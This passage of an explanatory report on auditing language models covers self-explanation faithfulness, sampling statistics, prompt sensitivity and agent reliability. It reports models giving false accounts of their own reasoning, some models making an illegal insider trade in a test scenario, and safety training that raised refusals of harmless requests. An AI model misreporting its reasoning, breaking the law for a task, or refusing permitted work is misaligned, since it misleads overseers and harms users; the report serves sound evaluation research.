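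Changing only something that should not matter can strengthen the premise. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) recommends adding an irrelevant message, such as a notice that calibration is complete, and checking whether the model's statements about its own uncertainty change. In its experiments, similar wording changed models' reports about themselves without changing how they functioned. Such a shift is better evidence of false reports than a contradiction between two ordinary chats, but it is not conclusive, because the message is part of the prompt and must change the model's internal activity in some way.

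A model's explanation of why it chose the octopus may be an account of what caused the choice or an argument for choosing octopuses. Two contradictory arguments aren't false reports, just as a lawyer who argues opposite sides in two trials hasn't misreported what persuaded them. The legal answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected can be read in the same way, since each was a competent argument for its side.

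Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations as arguments for people to evaluate. This removes many contradictions, but an argument for an answer doesn't show what would change that answer. They acknowledge that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. "I chose the octopus because it is clever" is also a causal claim, so it is false if cleverness had no effect on the choice, even if the model produced the sentence as a justification.

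Two different reasons can each be part of the cause. In *Sample binary causal claims*, a page of experiments from a project led by the researcher Adam Karvonen, a model corrected a message about smoke detectors. In 16 of 30 runs, it changed "the mentioned spare devices" to "the configured spare devices". It never made this change when "mentioned" was replaced with "these", or when "for configuration" in an earlier sentence was replaced with "for testing". One explanation could cite "mentioned" and another "configuration", and both would be correct, because the change needed both words. Two explanations conflict only if one denies the other, for example by stating that the earlier sentence had no effect.

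### Testing a stated reason

Comparing an explanation with the model's behaviour avoids most of these difficulties. The basic test has four steps:

1. Identify a factor that the explanation gives as a cause.
2. Run the original prompt many times and count how often the behaviour occurs.
3. Change only that factor and run the new prompt as many times.
4. Compare the two rates.

If the factor mattered, the rate should change. If the explanation denied that the factor mattered, the rate should stay about the same.

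*Sample binary causal claims* gives an example in which a user showed a model code for a film website written with Django, a Python tool for building sites. The code linked each film to its reviews through a database field named `relatedReviews`. When asked how to find a film's reviews, the model wrote `related_reviews` in 22 of 30 runs. Python programmers often write names in that style, but the code would have failed because the name has to match exactly. The table shows how often the error occurred after various changes to the prompt.

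| Change to the prompt | Runs using `related_reviews` |
|---|---|
| None | 73% (22 of 30) |
| Put the names of all the other fields in the usual Python style | 57% |
| Remove two settings that contain the word "reviews" | 47% |
| Ask the model to use the exact field names | 13% |
| Store the reviews as plain data instead of linked records | 0% |
| Rename the field `xyzFooBar` | 0% (0 of 30) |

The fall from 22 runs to none is far too large to be chance, but it would probably have happened whatever had caused the error, because the model had little reason to write `related_reviews` once `relatedReviews` had gone from the code. Better evidence about the cause is that the model copied `xyzFooBar` exactly and never changed it to `xyz_foo_bar`. This suggests that it restyled the original name partly because that name was made of familiar words. The type of field mattered too, since the error also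 disappeared when the name stayed the same but the field held plain data.

In the sampled answer, the model gave a different reason. It said the user had defined `related_name` as `related_reviews`, but the user had set it to `reviews`. The error still appeared in 47% of runs without that setting and a similar one, so the two settings were at most part of the cause.

The smaller effects in the table are uncertain. In the written analysis, the fall to 47% counts as evidence of a partial cause and the fall to 57% as evidence against one. If each test had 30 runs, these results differ by only three runs, and the margin of error on a fall from 73% is about ±24 percentage points.

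*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, the system behind these experiments. CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations with chatbots. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments to look for the cause, and a separate judge scores how well the results support its explanation.

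In one investigation, researchers asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program containing a function with two numeric inputs, `max` and `min`. Given 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. When the researchers renamed the inputs `a` and `b`, Gemma made this error in only 1 of 30 runs. Because renaming the inputs didn't change the correct answer, this result is clearer evidence of a cause than the result from renaming the database field.

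To build a test from these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate by at least 50 points and ineffective if it changed the rate by no more than 15, leaving out the results in between. They also filtered out edits that changed several things at once, and behaviour that shifted with minor rewording for no apparent reason, such as a story's main character changing from Sarah to Anna. A missing capital letter that changed an octopus to a dolphin in the model's output might well have failed the same filter. The test therefore favours behaviour with a clear cause, although their main conclusions were the same without the filters.

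In a summary of the work for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues say they rely on the measured rates rather than the written explanations. A model wrote those explanations, and many probably leave out details or are partly wrong.

### Allowing for changes that should not matter

Repeating each prompt accounts for run-to-run variation but not for prompt sensitivity. Changing the named factor also changes the text, and the model might have changed its answer after almost any edit. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore uses paraphrases as a baseline. Suppose that removing a patient's gender changes a model's advice in 20% of cases. If paraphrasing the prompt without removing the gender changes the advice in 18%, gender explains little of the effect. If paraphrasing changes it in only 2%, gender probably matters.

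*Compared to What?* describes this baseline as complementary to using the same random numbers for both prompts, as in the octopus example.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to classify a text, then edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change. The researchers gave each edited text back to the same model to check whether its answer changed. Larger models succeeded more often, and each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points to the success rate.

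When the researchers asked the models to identify the important words before editing, the edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked as evidence. But the edits changed the models' answers less reliably, so the extra step did not make the explanations more faithful.

The success rate is also an imperfect measure of what a model knows about itself, because a model can succeed by knowing how reviews work in general. For example, replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" in a film review would change the answer of almost any competent model.

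### How much explanations help with prediction

Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property researchers call simulatability. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Mayne, Kang and colleagues measured it in 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

The researchers used 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Most of the datasets contain real records, and the tasks include predicting heart disease, income and whether an employee will leave a job. The questions in a pair differed in at most two details, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. A second model, the predictor, received the first question and the tested model's answer, then predicted the tested model's answer to the second question. It did this once without the tested model's explanation and once with it. The researchers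 averaged the results of five predictors.

Their measure, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations provide:

NSG = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30:

NSG = (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30

In that case, the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

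All 18 models had positive scores overall, from 11% to 37%. The table gives results for five of them. An explanation counts as highly misleading if all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it.

| Model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
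| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. This may overstate the harm, because the definition of "highly misleading" doesn't require the predictors to have been right before they read the explanation.

GPT-5.2 gave one misleading explanation in a moral dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, because the numbers were equal, it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve into the men. The principle can't account for both choices, even though it sounds reasonable and GPT-5.2 could have repeated it every time for the original question.

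NSG varied widely between tasks. Averaged over all the models, it was 42.8% for predicting diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%. It also depended on the predictor. The two strongest predictors improved by about 5 points and the other three by 11 or 12, partly because the stronger ones had fewer errors to correct. When normalized for this, the scores of the two strongest are still only about 23%, compared with 33% to 36% for the others. A capable reader may therefore learn less from an explanation than the average scores suggest.

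Explanations can also help without containing any special knowledge of the model. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of it came from reasons another model would also have given.

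In one case where the difference mattered, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasized the employee's short time at the company, while Claude pointed to low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had more education and had been in the job longer. All five predictors correctly predicted GPT-5.2's new answer when given its own explanation, but all five were wrong when given Claude's.

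Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage as evidence of privileged access. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of it in a different test. They trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, then trained each model to predict the other's behaviour using the same data the other had learned from. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

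The results are compatible. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, the substitute explanations came from models that had not learned from examples of the original model's behavior. A model that usually gives great weight to time in a job may show that tendency in both its answers and its explanations without observing its own computation. Another model could learn the same tendency from enough examples.

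### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models. Many tests change the input and compare the answers, assuming that a model treats similar inputs similarly. But an answer can change because of run-to-run variation or a comma that has nothing to do with the stated reason. They want researchers to measure each effect separately and not rely on single runs.

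The objection applies to part of the study by Mayne and colleagues, who collected one answer to each question from each model. GPT-5.2 might swerve in some runs of either version of the dilemma, and if so, one pair of answers would not show that gender mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Mayne and colleagues did check how much random variation affected the average scores. They repeatedly sampled answers from two models and calculated the best possible score, which a predictor would get by always choosing the model's most likely answer. That limit was 77.8% for Qwen3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the actual scores were about 35%. Random variation therefore explains roughly a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

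Qwen3 32B scored 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3% on three versions of the prompt that described the model's role differently, for example as a physician or a cardiologist. The differences were not significant. This shows that the average gain is fairly stable, but not that an individual explanation stays the same. The comparison also didn't test small changes, such as those to commas and capitals.

Herrewijnen and colleagues describe another problem with tests that delete words. A model may still label a review positive after a tester removes every opinion word, because it falls back on what it learned in training. The result might mean the explanation was false, or that the model handles incomplete text differently. Mayne and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by comparing complete, realistic records.

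These are good reasons to repeat runs, use paraphrases as a baseline and keep the edited text natural, but they don't show that such tests are useless. If an irrelevant comma really changes the answer, an explanation that omits the comma is incomplete, even if mentioning it would sound awkward.

In *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raise the more basic objection that tests based only on a model's outputs measure whether its answers and explanations are consistent, not whether the explanations reflect how it reached those answers. They argue that a test of faithfulness would have to examine the model's inner workings, much as a lie detector measures blood pressure and sweating.

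Siegel, Camburu and colleagues (2024) reply in *The Probabilities Also Matter* that if changing an input changes the model's probabilities, its reasoning depends on that input, and researchers can check whether the explanation mentions it. They add that looking inside a model doesn't make a test reliable, and that researchers may need to combine methods.

Both sides are partly right, because an edit can show which inputs matter without showing how the model uses them. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 would pass any test that only changed the numbers, since carrying the 1 always predicts the correct total. Researchers had to examine Claude's internal activity to find that it used a different method. A test of inputs is enough for a loan applicant who wants to know whether a higher income would help, but not for someone who wants to know what method a model used.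 *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) similarly treats passing such tests as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

### Training explanations to match behaviour

When a model's explanations often fail to predict its behaviour, developers can train it to make them match. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) train models to say how their response would change if a particular part of the prompt, such as a hint, were missing. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models similarly on the more varied edits from CHIVE. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, and about as good as Claude Opus 4.8 given the same conversations.

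Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they included confident, specific predictions that were often wrong.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, train explanations and behaviour together. They ask a model how it handles a kind of request and, in a separate conversation, give it a request of that kind. A scoring system rates how well the explanation fits the response, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The researchers can train the explanation to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the explanation, or both:

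L = λ × L(behaviour) + (1 − λ) × L(explanation)

Here L is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. With λ = 0 only the explanations change, with λ = 1 only the behaviour changes, and with λ = 0.5 both change.

The researchers first tested the method on 100 imaginary coins, each with its own probability of landing heads. The model learned to produce realistic series of flips for every coin, but they told it the probabilities of only 50. For 40 of the others, they trained it to state a probability that fitted its own flips, and they kept the last 10 for testing.

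R² measures how well the stated probabilities match the model's flips. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a model that does no better than always stating the average. On the 10 test coins, R² rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins scored 0.62. Ten coins are a small sample, but the model evidently learned to describe a pattern in its behaviour that nobody had described to it.

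The second experiment tested Llama 3.1 8B on requests that a model might refuse, such as those that encourage discrimination. The model explained what it would and wouldn't do, and copies of the model instructed to follow different ethical theories judged whether its responses matched that explanation. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the explanation to write the requests for the third column of the table, which compares the results.

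| Training | NSG | Refused when its explanation implied it would | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 36% | 15% | 1% to 3% |
| Explanations only | 0.81 | 92% | Below 15% | 3% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Both | 0.66 | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |

Training the explanations made the model much more predictable, and training the behaviour made it safer. Pres and colleagues describe the increase in refusals of harmless messages as small, but behaviour training raised the rate from 1% to 10%, which users would probably notice.

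The negative NSG after behaviour training shows that consistency between a model's rules and its responses may not help an outsider predict those responses. Llama judged that the responses fit the rules better than before, but the rules were still vague. Gemini interpreted them differently and made worse predictions with them than without them.

Without safeguards, training often led the model to state the same vague principle, "be safe", for every situation. That principle fits almost any response, so it predicts very little. The model could also have become perfectly consistent by stating that it would refuse everything and then doing so. To prevent these outcomes, Pres and colleagues used more structured questions, several judges and a penalty for needless refusals.

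The method also needs examples where a rule applies and examples where it doesn't. Qwen3 8B refused so few requests that its training data contained little evidence of which ones it would refuse, so a vague rule could score as well as a precise one. The researchers also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, because training can only correct an explanation when the samples include the behaviour it gets wrong. They did not test whether the explanations stay accurate when people deliberately try to make the model break its rules.

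## Predicting and auditing a model whose answers vary

Someone who relies on a model may want to predict its next answer, how often it gives a certain answer, or the worst answer that any wording of the question would produce. A patient who asks once about a rash cares about the next answer. A hospital that handles thousands of such messages cares about how often the advice is bad, and a safety tester looks for the wording that produces the worst advice.

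In the worked example, the model answers "octopus" to the capitalised question 55% of the time. The best prediction of its next answer is therefore "octopus", but that prediction will be wrong 45% of the time however well the auditor knows the model, because the decoder uses a random number to choose the answer. The rate is much easier to predict. In 1,000 new chats, the number of "octopus" answers would fall between about 520 and 580 in 95% of cases. The worst case is the hardest to predict, because it may depend on a wording that nobody has tried.

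### Why a repeatable model can still surprise

With greedy decoding and a server that always rounds the same way, the model in the worked example always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but that answer still depends on the capital letter. An auditor who sends the capitalised question 1,000 times gets 1,000 identical answers and learns nothing about how the model answers the lower-case version.

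Repeatable output can still be hard to predict. A hash function, which computers use to check whether a file has changed, is an extreme example. It always turns the same text into the same code, but changing one letter produces a completely different code that nobody can guess from the first. Coin tosses are the opposite, because they aren't repeatable but come up heads about half the time over many tosses. Repeatability helps an auditor reproduce an answer a model has already given, but predicting its answer to a new prompt requires evidence from other prompts.

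An auditor can't try every prompt either. A question with ten optional features, such as an initial capital, a question mark or a greeting, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions even without any rewording. Auditors therefore have to sample the ways people ask a question, just as they sample the model's answers.

### How many runs a comparison needs

To find out whether letter case changes the rate of an answer, an auditor can run each version of the question many times and compare the two rates. The number of runs depends on how often the auditor is willing to be wrong. By convention, a test has a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (its significance level) and an 80% chance of finding a real difference of the expected size (its power). The number of runs needed for each version is then approximately

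n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. In the worked example, octopus has a rate of 55% for the capitalised question and 46% for the lower-case one:

n = 7.84 × (0.2475 + 0.2484) / 0.0081 ≈ 480

The auditor therefore needs about 480 runs of each version, or 960 in total. With ten runs of each, the test would detect the difference only about 7% of the time. The next table shows how quickly the required number of runs grows as the difference shrinks.

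| Rate for the capitalised question | Rate for the lower-case question | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 25% | 38 |
| 55% | 35% | 93 |
| 55% | 46% | 480 |
| 55% | 50% | 1,560 |
| 55% | 54% | about 39,000 |

Testing many versions also makes a false positive more likely. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% significance level and none of the edits has any effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one comparison will look significant. A simple remedy is to divide the significance level by 20, which raises the number of runs needed per version in the worked example from 480 to about 915.

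An auditor who controls the random numbers needs far fewer runs. If both versions of the question use the same random number, removing the capital letter switches the answer from octopus to dolphin in about 9% of pairs and never switches it from another animal to octopus. Six switches in one direction and none in the other are significant at the 5% level, because chance would produce a result that lopsided only 3% of the time. About 90 pairs give an 80% chance of seeing at least six switches. The advantage is greatest for single-token answers, because in long answers the two runs soon diverge and behave like separate samples.

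### What zero failures rule out

Safety tests often find no failures. If a model fails at rate p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 300 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure.

The limit applies only to the prompts the auditor sampled. If all 300 runs used one wording, it doesn't cover any other wording. Spreading the runs over 30 wordings, with ten runs each, helps, but repeating a wording adds little information if the wording largely determines the answer. If the model always answers a given wording the same way, the auditor has only 30 independent results, and as many as 9.5% of similar wordings could still cause a failure.

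Running new wordings is usually a better way to find rare failures than repeating the same one. Suppose that 2% of wordings make a model fail every time and the rest never do. An auditor who runs one randomly chosen wording 300 times has a 98% chance of missing the problem, compared with 0.2% for an auditor who runs 300 randomly chosen wordings once each. If every wording instead failed 2% of the time, both auditors would have a 0.2% chance of missing it, so varying the wording would be no worse than repeating it.

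This calculation assumes that the auditor draws wordings at random from those people use. Someone trying to make the model fail doesn't choose at random, so protecting against deliberate misuse also requires a targeted search.

### Crossing prompt versions with repeated runs

Running many wordings once each can reveal a failure, but it can't show whether the wording or chance caused it. A crossed design runs every version of the prompt several times, so it can distinguish the two. The table shows invented results for three models that each answered four versions of the favourite-animal question 100 times. Each number is the count of runs that produced "octopus".

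| Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52 | 47 | 51 | 50 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| C | 60 | 55 | 46 | 39 | 50% |

All three models have the same overall rate. If the auditor had run each version only once, A and B would have looked alike, with octopus in about half the answers. Repeated runs show that A's answers vary within every version and its rates hardly differ between versions, so the variation comes from sampling. B gives the same answer every time it gets the same version, so all of its variation comes from the wording.

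C is a mixture, and the auditor has to allow for chance before judging how much the wording matters. With 100 runs and a true rate near 50%, chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of about 5 points. C's four rates have a standard deviation of 9.3 points. Variances can be subtracted where standard deviations can't, so the part due to wording is

√(9.3² − 5²) ≈ 7.9 points

With ten runs of each version, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 16 points, enough to hide an effect of this size. Four versions are also too few to estimate precisely how much wordings in general differ. The design gives the auditor all three kinds of prediction: how mixed the answers to one prompt are, the average rate, and the highest rate among the versions tried.

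If the auditor can run model C 400 times, spreading those runs over more versions gives a better estimate of its average rate across wordings. With four versions and 100 runs each, the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is about 4.7 points. With 40 versions and ten runs each, it falls to 2.8 points. With 400 versions and one run each, it falls only slightly more, to 2.5, and the auditor can no longer separate the effect of wording from chance. Forty versions with ten runs each is therefore a reasonable compromise, and the auditor can then run any version that looks unusually bad several hundred more times.

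A full audit usually covers many questions, so it also has to allow for differences in their difficulty. NIST, the US government's standards institute, recommends using a generalized linear mixed model for this in its report AI 800-3. This statistical method estimates the difficulty of each question and the size of each source of variation together. NIST applied it to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty in a model's score more precisely than current techniques.

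### Judgements about values that depended on wording

A model's apparent values can also change with the prompt. Aithos' *Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior* uses a well-known test in which a model acts as a trader for a company close to bankruptcy. A colleague passes on a tip about a secret merger, and the model has to decide whether to trade on it, which would be illegal. The researchers wrote 36 versions of the scenario, varying names, punctuation, formatting and wording, and ran each one 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7.

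GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 never made the illegal trade. The other four models, from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba, sometimes did, and their rates varied enormously. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the highest and lowest rates was 88.7 points. Changing only the name of the company that employed the trader had a large effect on this model:

| Company name | Runs with an illegal trade |
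|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 77.3% |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% |
| Meridian Partners | 43.0% |

With 300 runs each, chance would typically produce a gap of about 6 points between the highest and lowest of four rates, so chance does not explain the 45-point gap. An auditor who tried only Meridian Partners would have concluded that the model usually obeys the law, and one who tried only Phoenix would have concluded the opposite.

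Some of the other edits changed the prompt's meaning as well as its wording. One rewrite replaced a promise that the stock would "skyrocket" with a prediction that it "should jump significantly", and changed the current loss from 7% to 8%. A trader could reasonably find the first tip more tempting, although neither makes the trade legal. Aithos found that changes to the overall wording had the largest effects, but these edits are also the most likely to change how tempting the trade is. The changes to company names are therefore clearer evidence that surface details affect the model's answers.

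The four models also broke the law more often in the original published scenario than on average across the new versions. Aithos suggests that the original contains subtle cues that the rewrites removed, or that the models learned the behaviour from the published paper. Selection could also explain the difference, since researchers who want to demonstrate a behaviour may settle on a wording that brings it out, and a typical rewording would then produce less of it.

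The other three models never broke the law across the 36 formulations, but if those were a random sample of similar wordings, each model could still break it in response to about 8% of such wordings. Models may also recognise such a well-known test, and Aithos itself warns that refusing in this test doesn't show that a model is robust in general.

A second case concerns the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas about who should live when a self-driving car's brakes fail. An earlier study had used it to compare the moral preferences of language models with those of people. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced that study's result for Llama 2 7B with 50,000 dilemmas. When they then replaced the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", almost all of the model's apparent preferences reversed.

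With the new labels, the model almost always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, so the reversal had little to do with morality. The original software had also split the groups unevenly between the two options. In about three quarters of the dilemmas that compared ages, the older group was in the first option. A model that always picked the second option would therefore appear to favour the young, even if it ignored age.

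Oh and Demberg then balanced the options and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest, gave the same answer to all 16 versions for 12.6% of the dilemmas. The other three did so for 1.3% or fewer. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 70B's answer to a dilemma differed from its answer to the original prompt.

| Change to the prompt | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
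| Two vertical bars between the sections | 10.9% |
| "Can you respond with one word only?" instead of an instruction | 11.3% |
| Three hash signs between the sections | 11.4% |
| "Better for you" instead of "better for autonomous driving" | 13.9% |
| The two dilemma outcomes in the opposite order | 19.3% |
| "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2" | 19.8% |
| The first option labelled "Case 2" and the second "Case 1" | 36.7% |

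The model ran at temperature 0.6, and the researchers did not measure how often its answer changed when the prompt stayed the same. Three unrelated edits changed about 11% of the answers, so much of that 11% may come from random sampling. Changes to the labels and the order of the options changed more answers, which is better evidence of a real effect. Sampling also lowers the number of dilemmas with 16 matching answers. A model that chose the same option 90% of the time under every wording would give 16 matching answers only about 19% of the time. A crossed design would have shown how much of the inconsistency came from the wording.

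Some preferences changed less than others across the prompt versions. Llama 3.1 70B was most consistent about saving more lives and saving people rather than pets. The models were generally accurate across the versions when one option killed people and the other spared them. An auditor could defend the claim that Llama 3.1 70B prefers to save more lives, but a claim about how it weighs a person's fitness or gender would need much stronger evidence.

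### Measuring the reliability of AI agents

An AI agent is a model that acts through other software, for example by searching the web or issuing refunds. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether an agent is dependable. The paper measures consistency, robustness, predictability and safety separately. Safety covers how often an agent breaks its rules and how much harm results.

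The researchers tested 15 models released over about two years, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve web pages and files. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and they used 26 of its tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions and also received five paraphrases of each task.

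Their measure of outcome consistency starts with the share of attempts at a task that succeed, p. The score for the task is

(2p − 1)²

and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five attempts or fails in all five scores 1. Four successes out of five give (0.6)² = 0.36, and three give (0.2)² = 0.04. Suppose two agents both have an accuracy of 70%. One always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks and always fails on the rest, so its consistency is 1, and its owner can send the difficult tasks to a person. The other has a 70% chance of success on every task. Over many attempts, its consistency approaches (0.4)² = 0.16, and nobody can tell which customer will be unlucky.

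With only five attempts, chance raises the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but it would score 0.2 on average, because five attempts can't split evenly between successes and failures.

Prompt robustness is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original instructions, capped at 1. If accuracy falls from 70% to 63%, the score is 0.9. Because the ratio compares averages, changes on individual tasks can cancel out and leave it unchanged.

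Predictability has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the audit. It is whether the confidence an agent reports after each task predicts its success. Calibration measures whether an agent that reports 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Discrimination measures whether it reports more confidence when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't distinguish its failures from its successes.

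Reliability improved much less than accuracy over the two years. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The agents usually handled faults such as failed connections well, but many remained sensitive to paraphrasing. The newest models handled paraphrases modestly better. Calibration, which is how closely a model's average confidence matches its accuracy, improved noticeably. Discrimination, which is the ability to pick out the tasks it will get wrong, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

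The researchers set the temperature to zero where they could but ran reasoning models with their default settings, so some of the differences between those models' attempts may come from sampling. The study also used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each, so other tasks or software could give different results.

Errors in a benchmark can distort these scores, because an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Other researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. Almost every agent looked more predictable on those 26 than on the full 50.

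The review *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the same four categories. For systems that act on the world or keep a memory, it adds two more, which are whether the system can recover from a failure and whether people can govern it. How much reliability an agent needs depends on who checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone.

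### What to record

An auditor who finds a bad answer will want to reproduce it, but the user's question is rarely enough to do that. The table, adapted from Hydari and Iqbal, lists the places where variation enters an agent and what a person would have to control at each.

| Part of the system | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model received, including system instructions, earlier messages, retrieved documents, stored memory and the list of tools |
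| Decoder | Temperature, top-k or top-p limits, and the state of the random-number generator |
| Model and server | Exact model version, numerical format, hardware and batching, where the provider reveals them |
| Surrounding software | Versions and rules of the programs that interpret the output, retry failed steps or block actions |
| Tools and outside world | Every search result, database entry and other response that the agent received |

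The record should contain the prompt exactly as it reached the model, including capitals and spaces, because software between the user and the model may have trimmed or rewritten it. TAIRC's *Reproducibility Begins Before the First Prompt Is Run* also includes the provider, the region, the access tier and any such software in the record, since a model's name seldom identifies the whole system that produced an answer.

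To replay an agent's run, the auditor gives the agent the recorded tool responses instead of letting it contact the live services, which may have changed. If a company hosts the model, exact replay may be impossible even with a complete record. In that case, the auditor can send the recorded prompt several hundred times to estimate how often the bad answer occurs, which is often more useful than reproducing it once. If the bad answer doesn't recur, the saved output still proves that it happened.

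### What official guidance asks for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary government guidance on testing models. The draft lists the number of runs per question among the settings an evaluator should choose. It also discusses sensitivity to prompts and warns that a statistical analysis may fail to account for the prompt's format.

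NIST's draft of AI 800-2 treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team behind the agent study, argues that this is too weak and that repeated runs should be a basic requirement. It also asks NIST to recommend that evaluators systematically paraphrase prompts and report worst-case results, and to warn them against presenting a single run as proof of a reliable ability.

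The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The report advises evaluators to choose enough questions and runs for adequate statistical power within their budget. It also advises them to settle the prompt format in advance as part of a written protocol, and to document any change they make to the prompt during testing, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

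Under the guidance, the choice of prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Giving every model the same prompt makes a comparison fairer, but if the prompt suits one model badly, the score will understate what that model can do. An evaluator who wants to know the limits of a model's ability may therefore search for the prompt that works best. The resulting score measures best-case performance. It will usually be higher than the success rate an ordinary user would see, and it provides little information about the worst case.

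The document mainly covers tests of ability. It leaves out tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way (such as the insider-trading scenario), tests of agents, and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to Rabanser and colleagues, among others. Official guidance is therefore most limited in areas where wording has had some of its largest effects. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets a firmer standard for some evaluations by requiring them to be reproducible, but a reproducible evaluation can still test only one wording.

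### Treating an explanation as a hypothesis

An auditor can also ask the model why it gave an answer, but models in general have not proved to be better sources on their own behaviour than outside observers. In tests by Blandfort and Pawar, the average behaviour of other models predicted a model's behaviour better than its own predictions did. The model's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis because it suggests which part of the prompt to change.

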